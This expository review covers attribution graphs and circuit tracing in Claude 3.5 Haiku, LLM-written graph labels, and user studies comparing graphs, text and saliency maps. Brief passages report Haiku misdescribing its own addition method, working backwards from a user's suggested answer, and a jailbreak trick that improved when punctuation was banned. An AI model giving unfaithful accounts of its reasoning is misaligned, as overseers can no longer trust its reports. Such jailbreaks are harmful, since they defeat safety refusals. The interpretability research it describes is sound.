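A computed highlight can show that a word in the prompt affected the answer, but not how. An attribution graph estimates the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes the method that much of the later work builds on. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The graphs can reveal steps that don't appear in the model's written output, but they are incomplete, and people have to make many choices before one is readable.

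### A readable stand-in for the model

A language model processes text in layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between words. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes the information at each word with many simple units called neurons. Neurons make poor nodes for a graph because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

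Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network to reproduce the MLPs' output while keeping nearly all of its units at zero. These units, called *features*, often respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

The design is called a cross-layer transcoder because a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of every layer after it. This makes the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an imitation with separate features for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version merged these into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model does repeat the step, the graph doesn't show it.

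The imitation isn't accurate enough to use alone. Ameisen and colleagues substituted it for the MLPs in an 18-layer research model and compared the modified model's next-token predictions with the original's. The predictions matched half the time on a test that excluded easy cases, where the original gave its prediction a probability above 80%.

To study one prompt, researchers correct the stand-in model in two ways. They copy the attention patterns and some scaling factors from the real model's run on that prompt and hold them fixed. They also add back whatever the features failed to reproduce at each layer. The corrected stand-in then gives exactly the same output as the real model. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

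### Edges and error nodes

With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is simple multiplication. If *a* is the activity of the earlier feature and *w* is the weight of its connection to the later one, the edge between them has the value

```
A = a × w
```

The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. The graph also has nodes for the words of the prompt, the likely next tokens, and the corrections. Each correction is an *error node*, which stands for the part of the model's computation that the features don't capture. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can tell what they represent.

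Here is a small invented graph. A feature that promotes the word "Austin" gets 5 units of input from a Texas feature, 3 from the word "capital", 1 directly from the word "Dallas" and 1 from an error node. The Texas feature gets 80% of its own input from "Dallas" and 20% from another error node. Multiplying the shares along each path and adding the results gives each starting point's influence on "Austin":

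```
Dallas:        0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5
capital:       0.3
error nodes:   0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2
```

This is the same sum over paths that Walker and Ewetz use for sentences. The direct edge from "Dallas" is weak, but half of the influence starts there. A fifth starts at error nodes, so a reader working backwards from the answer cannot trace that part any further. The calculation ignores plus and minus signs, so an edge that strongly suppresses an answer also counts as influence.

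Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph explains. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that can be traced from the prompt to the output. In the invented graph, it is 0.8. The more lenient *completeness score* averages the explained share of each node's direct inputs, with more weight on influential nodes. The explained share is 0.9 for the Austin feature and 0.8 for the Texas feature, and the weighted average is 0.87.

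The graph for the last word of "Examiner interviews are available via telephone" had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score means that nearly two fifths of the influence came from error nodes, which a reader cannot trace back to the prompt.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". It might have worked this out in two steps, by getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to the capital. It might also have memorised a similar sentence during training. In simplified form, the main part of the graph looks like this:

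```
"Dallas"   -->  Texas  ----------+
                                 +-->  say "Austin"  -->  Austin
"capital"  -->  say a capital  --+
```

Each label between the prompt and the answer is the researchers' name for a group of features. The graph supports the two-step explanation, but it also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use the two steps and a shortcut at the same time.

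The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features inside Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features stayed much the same, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave words that weren't capitals.

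In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They graphed the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. They then reran the Dallas prompt with the Texas features suppressed and the California features switched on, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If it had only been repeating a memorised sentence about Dallas, this change should not have produced California's capital.

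Tests like this one are less demanding than they sound. To change an answer, researchers often have to push features below zero or far above their usual level. Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. With attention held fixed, a direct edge is almost certain to pass the test, because the test largely repeats the calculation that produced the edge. A change in the model's final answer is therefore better evidence than a change in the next feature in the graph.

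### An addition that Haiku described wrongly

Haiku can add 36 and 59 to get 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done this, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but the graph has no node for carrying. It has two main routes that run side by side:

- **Rough size:** features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
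- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The routes meet near the end, where the model combines "close to 92" and "ends in 5" to get 95. Lindsey and colleagues found the same set of features when they made a graph for the conversation in which Haiku gave its explanation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its own method of adding developed separately during training.

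Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by suppressing features. Without the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. The rough-size route was mostly unaffected. But without the features for "ends in 9", Haiku answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 by the same logic would give 92. The experiments are better evidence that the two routes are separate than they are for any exact account of the digits.

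A text error report could therefore give a plausible but wrong cause. Suppose the model had answered 85 and, when asked, blamed a forgotten carry, a mistake that does produce 85. If the model adds the way the graph suggests, it doesn't carry, so this explanation would be wrong. The last digit of 85 is right, so one would look for the fault in the rough-size route. A premise graph of the model's explanation would only repeat the claim about carrying.

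### Where people decide what the graph shows

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues first prune it to make it readable. Software ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones, which together account for about 80% of the total influence. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

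The threshold makes a large difference. These results are for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score now counts pruned nodes as unexplained.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 27 nodes is much easier to take in than one of 236, but by this measure it leaves 42% unexplained instead of 13%. The published diagrams are even simpler, with perhaps a dozen boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is about maths.

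*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports scores for one such diagram, which shows the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. People had sorted 21 features into five named groups. The diagram's completeness score was 0.70, but its replacement score was only 0.30, so most of the influence from the prompt to the answer ran outside the named groups.

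Grouping features involves judgement too, and Ameisen and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective". In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", they merged three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym. For another prompt, they put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

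The labels can also be wrong. Researchers usually label a feature after reading text that activates it. Ameisen and colleagues took one arithmetic feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the mistake by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but no such check exists for a feature that seems to be about refusing a request.

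### Having language models write the labels

Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes, but that understanding the graph as a whole usually takes one to two hours. Several groups have tried to automate this analysis.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) groups a model's own neurons and doesn't need a trained imitation. It gives each neuron a profile with two parts: how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activity, and how much it raised or lowered each likely next token. Neurons are grouped together if both parts are similar. ADAG combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. Two neurons with a similarity of 0.9 for their inputs and 0.1 for their effects have a harmonic mean of 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5, so they are unlikely to share a group.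 A person still chooses the number of groups.

One language model then writes several possible labels for each group. Another predicts the group's profile from each label alone, and ADAG keeps the label that gives the best prediction. On questions about state capitals, the average correlation between predicted and real profiles was 0.77 for ADAG's input labels and 0.78 for human ones. For effects on the output, ADAG's labels scored 0.81 and the human ones 0.65. ADAG has an advantage in this comparison because it selects its labels by the same score. Even so, the human label for the inputs of the "say Austin" group scored 0.67, against 0.44 for ADAG's.

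*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, August 2026) describes a simpler pipeline. GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, adds the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups. Annotating a heavily pruned graph costs about five cents, and annotating one with 585 features costs about 60 cents.

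Patel and colleagues tested the pipeline on 100 two-step questions, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. It found a group of features for the right state or country in 97. It missed features that were present in the graph in two of the others, and the pruned graph for the third had none. Amplifying these groups made the correct answer more likely and suppressing them made it less likely, even on questions the model had first got wrong. On those questions, a developer could see from the graph that the model had reached the right state but not its capital.

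The researchers knew which node to look for in all 100 questions. Searching without a known target was much less productive. Patel and colleagues had the pipeline annotate 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia, and GPT-5.4 picked ten for people to review. They found two of these interesting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and groups for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model's full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

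Patel and colleagues also compared the pipeline's groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. A language model correctly picked which of ten features belonged to a group 81% of the time with the pipeline's groups and 67% with the human groups. This shows that the pipeline's groups are consistent, but not that they explain the model better. A language model also wrote the descriptions of the human groups, so the test did not measure the quality of human labels. For arithmetic, the pipeline's labels were too coarse to show the known structure. The pipeline would probably miss the kind of detail that showed Haiku's account of carrying to be false.

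Birardi and Paulo group features by fixed rules instead. They check where each feature responds in four or five related prompts. One feature seemed to respond to "is" in the Dallas prompt, but in the other prompts it responded to whatever word came just before "capital". The rules therefore label it as promoting the word "capital".

Birardi and Paulo tested their groups by trying to change the model's answer from another state's capital to Austin. This worked for 40 of 49 states with their groups, 38 with groups that people had made for the Dallas graph, and none with random features. Their software tried several combinations of groups and strengths for each pair, so these are best-case results. The success rate was 73% across all pairs of states, but only 19% when they used the same method to change a painter's first name.

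### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published examples from the successes and say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One cause is that attention is held fixed, so the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active just after that option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, the step that anyone investigating a wrong answer would want to see.

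Error nodes can also make up most of a graph. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal to its source because almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. The features imitate the model least well on unusual text like this. Models may well make more mistakes on unusual prompts, in which case the graphs would be least complete where people most need them.

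A graph normally leaves out inactive features, even though an inactive feature can cause an error. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that Haiku once invented an answer about a researcher's papers because the researcher's name was familiar enough to suppress these features. They had to compare prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and the made-up Michael Batkin, to find the features missing from the graph.

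The nodes and edges that appear in a graph are reasonable but imperfect guides to the real model. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of switching the earlier feature off in the model. When they disturbed the stand-in and the real model in the same way, the directions of the resulting changes had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

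*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) searches the model itself, rather than a stand-in, for the connections that matter for one question. On average, 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a multiple-choice question. In the small Llama model used for the case studies, that is still around 5,000 connections. The nodes are whole MLPs and attention heads, so they don't come with meanings such as "Texas". The resulting graph is closer to the real model than a graph of a stand-in, but harder to read.

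Outsiders can make attribution graphs only for models whose internal values they can access, which users of closed chat assistants can't do. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for making the graphs for popular open models, and a website for exploring them. The library also lets users label the graphs in a browser and change features to see how the output responds.

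### Do the graphs help people predict or diagnose a model?

No published experiment seems to have directly tested what people learn from an attribution graph. Interventions only test whether the graph matches the model, and the scores for automatic labels only test whether one language model can use another's descriptions. An experiment could give some people the graph and others the model's own explanation, then ask both groups how the model will answer a changed prompt or where an error began.

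The nearest evidence is the researchers' own use of the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and told it that they had got 4 as the answer. The last step was to multiply by 5. In the graph, features for 4 and for dividing by 5 led to the intermediate value 0.8, which suggested that Haiku had worked backwards from the answer it was given. Suggesting a different answer consistently changed the "calculation", as it should if Haiku was working backwards. When the problem needed only the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the researchers suggested.

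Lindsey and colleagues also tested a prediction about a trick prompt that got Haiku to start a dangerous answer before refusing. The graph linked the refusal to the start of a new sentence, so they told Haiku not to use punctuation. The trick then worked somewhat better. The graph did not show the whole mechanism, part of which seemed to depend on attention.

These predictions were successful, but the experts who made them knew the method and, in the cosine case, already had a clear guess about the cause. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgement because they did not register their hypotheses in advance or run a blinded comparison. Their interface also takes time to learn. They warn against relying on the method for safety audits because it would be quite likely to miss a dangerous computation. A graph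 with no sign of a problem is therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe.

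## Whether people find errors better with diagrams than with text

Graphs of written reasoning are easier to test on ordinary readers than graphs of a model's internals, because anyone who can follow the argument can judge whether it is right. In the most direct test, Zhou and colleagues gave students maths solutions with planted errors, and students who saw a graph found more of the errors than students who read plain text. But the main figures are hard to interpret, because the page with the graph differed from the plain text in several other ways and nearly all the solutions were wrong.

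### Four formats for the same solutions

The plain-text format had the question, a few paragraphs of reasoning and the final answer. The other three formats were interactive:

- **iCoT** (interactive chain of thought) kept the text but split it into separate steps.
- **iPoT** (interactive program of thought) rewrote the solution as lines of pseudo-code, with a panel that tracked the value of each variable.
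- **iGraph** drew the solution as a node-link diagram, with values as nodes and operations as edges.

Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned one format to each of 129 undergraduates at two American universities, all of whom had taken at least one maths course beyond high school. They later removed four people who had been unusually fast or slow, leaving 125.

Each person checked ten solutions of four to seven steps. One was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of error, such as a miscalculation, a wrong unit conversion, a missing step or an invented fact. Participants decided whether each solution was correct and, if they thought it was wrong, entered the step containing the error. They had no time limit but could not go back and change an answer.

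| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text (iCoT) | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code (iPoT) | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph (iGraph) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

People were significantly more accurate with all three interactive formats than with plain text on both accuracy measures. Graph users were about seven seconds faster than text readers on average, but times varied so widely that no two formats differed significantly in speed.

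### Marking everything wrong scores 90%

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so someone who marked every solution wrong without reading it would get 90% of the verdicts right, which is better than the average in any group. The participants' lower scores show that they weren't doing this. But a format that only made people more suspicious would also have raised their scores, and the verdicts alone can't rule that out.

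They can rule out one possibility. The score is nine parts wrong solutions rejected and one part correct solutions accepted:

```
score = 0.9 × (wrong solutions rejected) + 0.1 × (correct solutions accepted)
```

The plain-text group averaged 73.5%, so it must have rejected between 70.6% and 81.7% of the wrong solutions, depending on how many correct ones it accepted. The graph group must have rejected between 84.0% and 95.1%. These ranges don't overlap, so the graph group rejected more of the wrong solutions. The ranges for interactive text and code overlap with the plain-text range.

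It is much harder to tell whether graph users also rejected more correct solutions, because each person saw only one. That gave about 31 such judgments per format. If 80% of those were right, the margin of error would be around 14 points either way. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say that an even split between correct and incorrect solutions would have needed 18 solutions per person, which they thought would tire people out.

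Finding the faulty step is a better measure because being suspicious of every solution doesn't help much with it. Someone who marked every solution wrong and then guessed would name the faulty step between 14% and 25% of the time. The gap between graph and text is also wider on this measure, at 19 points instead of 12. It isn't quite clear whether the percentages cover all the wrong solutions or only the ones a person had marked wrong, but the graph group is well ahead either way.

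Some of that gap may come from how easily participants could report the step rather than how easily they could find it. They typed their answer into a box, and a page that shows one step at a time may make it easier to keep track of which step is which.

### Mistakes in the statistics

Zhou and colleagues first tested whether the four formats differed, using the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and compares the groups' ranks. They report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for verdicts, faulty steps and time. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the three measures have different data. The result is least believable for time, where no two formats differed significantly.

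They then compared the formats two at a time with the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every person in one group with every person in the other and counts how often the first person did better, with a tie counting as half. The differences between text readers and graph users were large. If the two groups were about equal in size, there were roughly 960 pairings. The text reader did better in 221.5 of them (about 23%) on verdicts and in 153 (about 16%) on faulty steps.

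Zhou and colleagues give another count, 300.8 for faulty steps with interactive text, that can't be right because a count made up of ones and halves can't end in .8.

These mistakes matter more for the interactive text results than for the graph results. The p-values for interactive text are 0.047 for verdicts and 0.045 for faulty steps, so a small correction could raise either above the usual limit of 0.05. This is much less likely for the graph, where the values are 0.003 and below 0.001.

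Zhou and colleagues also compared the formats on each of the nine error types separately and found no significant difference for any of them. They conclude that the benefit applies to errors in general. The data are too limited to support that conclusion, because each person saw only one error of each type, which again leaves about 31 verdicts per format.

Graphs may help people find some kinds of error more than others. In the tile problem, "120 / 12 = 12" is wrong in any format, and a graph does little more than set the line apart. A missing step should be easier to see in a graph, because a value appears with nothing leading to it.

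### How much of the gain comes from the graph

All three interactive formats had the question next to the solution, a summary of it, colour-coded variables and step buttons. The plain text had none of these. The graph page also had explanatory text below the graph, so its users could read the argument as well as see it as a graph.

Interactive text is therefore the most useful comparison, because it had the additions but no graph. It raised the share of faulty steps found by 13.2 points over plain text, and the graph raised it by another 5.9 points. About 70% of the total gain in faulty steps found, and about 60% of the gain for verdicts, appeared without a graph.

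The remaining difference could be chance, since Zhou and colleagues found no significant differences among the three interactive formats in their tests of verdicts. The formats may still differ, because a real five-point advantage for the graph could easily go undetected in groups of this size. Adding a group with a static graph, without colours, summary or buttons, would have given a much better idea of what the drawing itself contributes.

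It is also unclear which of the additions helped. In a questionnaire, 97% of graph users gave a neutral or positive rating to seeing one step at a time, compared with 82% for interactive text and 57% for code. These figures include neutral ratings, so they overstate how many people liked the feature. Opinions also did not always match performance. Interactive-text users found many more faulty steps than the plain-text group, but they rated their format lower than graph users rated theirs for understanding the solution and spotting errors.

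There is other evidence that better text can make reasoning easier to follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) asked separate groups of people to rate different versions of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, all in prose. Ratings for understanding rose from 3.46 for the raw text to above 4.2 for both a summary and an explanation written afterwards. Participants only gave ratings, so the study doesn't show that they would have found more errors.

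In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, students found planted errors in short solutions more often with an interactive graph page than with plain text, but the experiment doesn't establish that the graph caused the difference.

It also applies to readers who could have solved the problems without the explanation. The participants were students, and the problems were meant for children in about the third to eighth grades. Zhou and colleagues compare the participants to programmers who review someone else's code, and argue that checking an answer is a different task from working one out. That is reasonable, but people often ask a model about things they could not work out themselves. A child who is still learning to convert inches to feet may not recognise a wrong conversion, even if the page displays it clearly.

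### Graphs against well-organised text

Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their puzzle experiment. They produced the graph and the text from the same set of linked statements, and formatted the text with headings and bullet points like an ordinary chatbot answer. The graph still had one advantage, because its users could open and close branches of the argument.

The graph's advantage came from the hard verbal puzzles. On those, people who saw the graph were 20 percentage points less likely than text readers to accept a wrong argument, and 18 points more likely to replace it with the right answer. The two groups took about the same time.

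This experiment had a better balance of right and wrong arguments than Zhou and colleagues' did, with wrong ones for four of the ten hard puzzles. If the graph had changed only how people treated wrong arguments, the share of hard puzzles they judged correctly should have risen by about 8 points (0.4 × 20). It rose by 5.7, which was not quite statistically significant. The difference suggests that graph users also rejected around 4 points more of the correct arguments. Part of the benefit may therefore come from suspicion, but most of it seems to come from better judgement.

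In their test of ReTrace, Felder and colleagues also compared raw text with two visual layouts, nested boxes and a timeline, which had the same content and the same four phases. The question closest to finding a faulty step was where the model became confident in its answer. Of the 18 participants, 13 got this right with the nested boxes, 11 with the raw text and eight with the timeline.

People were much more accurate with the layouts on another question, which asked how much of its reasoning the model had spent checking its work. The typical error was 0.3 percentage points with either layout and 14.6 with the raw text. But both layouts displayed the percentage for each phase, so people only had to read it off. A sentence giving the same percentage would presumably have worked as well.

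Felder and colleagues found no significant difference in time either. They suggest that people spent time exploring the new layouts, or that clicking and expanding took up any time saved on reading. The VibeTrace study found a large time saving, but its log was much longer and messier than a maths solution.

### When a diagram doesn't suit the task

A diagram can prevent mistakes if it shows the distinction that people tend to miss. For example, people easily confuse *all A are B* with *all B are A*. An Euler diagram, which draws each group as a circle, puts circle A inside circle B for the first statement and circle B inside circle A for the second. *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (2026) describes this as a known benefit for people, but its own tests were on language models, whose accuracy was about the same with diagrams as with sentences.

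A premise graph should help most when readers struggle to track which statements rely on which. The results from Wang and colleagues fit this, because verbal logic puzzles with seven objects to put in order involve more links than the easy puzzles.

Wang and colleagues attribute the graph's poor results on visual puzzles to its lack of connection to the image. Performance was worse with the graph on both easy and hard visual puzzles, so difficulty alone does not explain the poor results. Participants asked for highlighting on the image itself, and more than a quarter of those who had only text asked for something similar.

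Graphs also stop helping when they contain too much. Before their main experiment, Wang and colleagues showed ten regular users of language models an early version with a full sentence in each node. Some said it was like reading the text again, and others said the graph was too big to navigate. One suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five nodes in each. That allows 20 nodes at most, far fewer than the 150 or so sentences in a long chain of thought. The finished version shortened the node text and hid the deeper layers until the user opened them. Even so, 17.5% of people who used it for verbal puzzles complained about the branching.

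The reader's willingness to make an effort seems to matter too. Wang and colleagues measured this with a short questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking hard. On verbal puzzles, people who scored high were 19.5 points less likely to accept a wrong argument when they saw the graph. Among people who scored low, there was no reliable difference between the formats. The researchers did not design the experiment to test this pattern, so it needs confirming. Across both kinds of puzzle, people who enjoyed thinking hard were also more likely to reject correct arguments when they had the graph.

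Experience with a format can also affect how people feel about it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the code format took more effort for people not used to reading code. But people who used it found about as many faulty steps as those who used interactive text, so an unfamiliar format is not necessarily worse.

Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of recommender systems in which people found graphs more usable and intuitive than lists of important features, but sometimes understood more from text.

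### Error messages for programmers

Programmers have had to find faults from written reports for decades. A compiler translates code into a form the computer can run. If the code breaks the rules of the programming language, the compiler rejects it and prints a message. These messages are notoriously hard to read, and researchers have tried rewriting them and replacing them with pictures.

Rewording error messages has had mixed results. *ChameleonIDE* (2023) cites a study of more than 200 beginners in which rephrased messages reduced errors in their code. *Targeted Example Generation for Compilation Errors* (2019) cites one study in which improved messages helped novices repair errors and others in which the extra information made no significant difference. It also cites a finding that a message's structure and position on the screen matter more than how much information it contains. Language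 models can now rewrite messages automatically, but *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) notes that in earlier research the new versions were sometimes clearer without reliably helping people fix their programs.

As this history shows, comparing a diagram with text can be misleading if the comparison treats all text as the same. A diagram may do better only because the original message was badly written or in the wrong place.

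*REVIS* (2023) describes a tool that changes both the form and the content of error messages for Rust, a programming language with strict rules about how long a reference to a piece of data stays valid. The tool draws each reference's valid period to the right of the code, where it doesn't cover anything. The standard messages use colour to connect related errors but don't show where each period begins and ends. A programmer who did better with REVIS might therefore be benefiting from the extra information, the drawing or its position.

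The same problem affects the most impressive result in this field. *An Interactive Debugger for Rust Trait Errors* (2025) tested a tool called Argus on another kind of Rust error. A *trait* is a named set of abilities that a type of data can have. A type may need one trait to qualify for another, so the compiler often has to check a chain of requirements. If one fails deep in the chain, the error message may mention only a requirement further up. Argus shows the whole chain as a tree that the programmer can open and close.

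Each participant worked on four faulty programs, two with Argus and two without, for up to ten minutes each. They could also use any other tools, including web searches and AI chatbots. The results cover 100 attempts, half with Argus.

| | With Argus | Without Argus |
|---|---|---|
| Found the fault | 84% | 38% |
| Fixed the fault | 50% | 32% |
| Median time to find it | 3 min 3 s | 9 min 58 s |
| Median time to fix it | 8 min 7 s | 10 min (the limit) |

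The 46-point gap in finding the fault is more than twice the gap between graph and plain text in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. But Argus and the compiler's message did not contain the same information, so they were not what Larkin and Simon call informationally equivalent. In one task, based on the game engine Bevy, the problem was that a type lacked a particular trait, and the message never mentioned that trait. Without Argus, people working on tasks with branching trees noticed that the key trait was involved only 29% of the time. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the tree from the effect of the missing facts.

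Very few participants read the whole message. Many saw it in a small pop-up box that cut most of it off, partly because the type names were written out in full and were very long. Argus shortened the names and linked each one to its definition. Several people said they would use the tool for those links alone, but a text message could also include them.

Argus also depends on choosing what to show first. In a separate test on 17 faulty programs, the typical tree had 2,554 nodes and the largest had 36,794, too many to read in a drawing. Argus ranks the failed requirements by a rule, which put the real cause first in every program. The compiler's own message was typically two steps away from that cause. Without a good ranking, the tree might have been much less useful, and no reliable ranking exists yet for the steps in a model's reasoning.

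Even with the ranking, several people felt overwhelmed. Some got lost in the tree and worked on things that weren't wrong, and those who opened a whole chain at once tended to spend longer on irrelevant details. All of them had read a tutorial and followed a live demonstration beforehand, so people without any training could find the tool harder to use.

Earlier tools helped programmers much less. The Argus paper identifies only two others for this kind of error whose designers had measured programmers' performance. One was ChameleonIDE, which lets programmers step through the compiler's reasoning about types in the language Haskell, and its effects were extremely small. The other, for the language OCaml, added the origin of each conflict to the error message and had no significant effect. The interactive formats in the maths experiment also had step controls, but ChameleonIDE's results show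 that such controls don't guarantee an improvement.

Argus also helped programmers find faults much more than it helped them fix them. With the tool, they found the fault in 42 of 50 attempts but fixed only 25. Without it, they found 19 and fixed 16. Some of the extra faults they found with Argus were probably the harder ones, and some people ran out of time. Programmers who knew which requirement had failed also still had to work out what to write instead. In the Bevy example, about 30 other types have the missing trait, and a programmer has to understand both the game engine and the program to choose among them.

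## Whether visual explanations help people reject wrong answers

The students who checked maths solutions for Zhou and colleagues had good reason to be suspicious, because nine in ten solutions were wrong. People who take advice from an AI system usually receive mostly correct advice, haven't been told to expect an error, and have to decide each time whether to act on it. A picture that helps someone find a planted mistake may not help someone who isn't looking for one, and may even reassure them.

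### Counting right and wrong advice separately

If an AI system is right 80% of the time, accepting everything scores 80%, but the user then acts on every mistake the system makes. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to over-reliance. Researchers split it into accuracy on right advice, which falls when people reject good advice, and accuracy on wrong advice, which falls when they accept bad advice. If *e* is the share of the advice that is wrong, then

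```
overall accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy on right advice
                     + e   × accuracy on wrong advice
```

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions like the one about the bathroom floor and gets 80 right. A reader who accepts all 100 answers scores 80%. A reader who accepts 70 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones also scores 80%, but acts on half as many wrong answers.

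An explanation can make people more willing to agree with the AI, which raises their accuracy when its advice is right and lowers it when the advice is wrong. It can also help people tell good advice from bad, which can raise accuracy in both cases.

### Chest X-rays with text, a map or both

Kayser and colleagues used this measure to compare text with pictures. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays. The AI suggested one finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

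The 80 cases came in four blocks of 20, in random order. In one block, participants saw only the suggestion. In the others, they also saw a saliency map, a written explanation, or both. The same image classifier made all the suggestions, but the researchers told participants that each block used a different AI so that their opinion of one format wouldn't carry over to the next. The best fifth of participants earned double pay.

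Grad-CAM produced the coloured maps. The classifier's feature maps had only 7 by 7 cells, so the colouring could pick out an area of the chest but no fine detail. A model trained on sentences from real radiology reports generated the written explanations, which linked the suggested finding to evidence in the image.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four formats. When the advice was wrong, though, people given only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people given both text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than people given only a map. Kayser and colleagues conclude that text alone leads to over-reliance, and that adding a map reduces it.

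These two figures compare text only with the other explanations. The comparison with no explanation covers a narrower group of cases, in which the advice was wrong but the explanation contained a lot of correct information. In those cases, people who saw text were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw only its suggestion.

The same willingness to agree helped when the AI was right. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, people with text did 6.6 points better than those with the map and 5.7 points better than those with both. Overall, participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% with the other formats. Someone who judged every case perfectly would have agreed 70% of the time, so text users agreed too often when the AI was wrong, but not overall.

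This did not show in the overall average because the advice was wrong in only 30% of the cases. Text users scored 7.3 points lower on those cases, which on its own would have lowered their overall average by 2.2 points. Scoring 3.1 points higher when the advice was right offset that drop. With a less accurate AI, the same behaviour would have lowered their overall average.

All these figures are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between images. Kayser and colleagues registered their plan in advance, but they ran many comparisons, and some results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

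### When the explanation doesn't match the advice

Three radiologists rated the correctness of every explanation beforehand. They judged how correctly it accounted for the finding when the advice was right, and how well it pointed out things in the image that would have been relevant to the suggested finding when the advice was wrong. Kayser and colleagues then split the explanations into a better and a worse half, giving four combinations of advice and explanation quality.

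| Advice | Explanation | Kayser and colleagues' name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | Convincing | The AI finds pneumonia and explains it well. People are very accurate, especially with text. |
| Right | Poor | Confusing | The AI finds aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs) but explains it badly. People do worse than with no explanation. |
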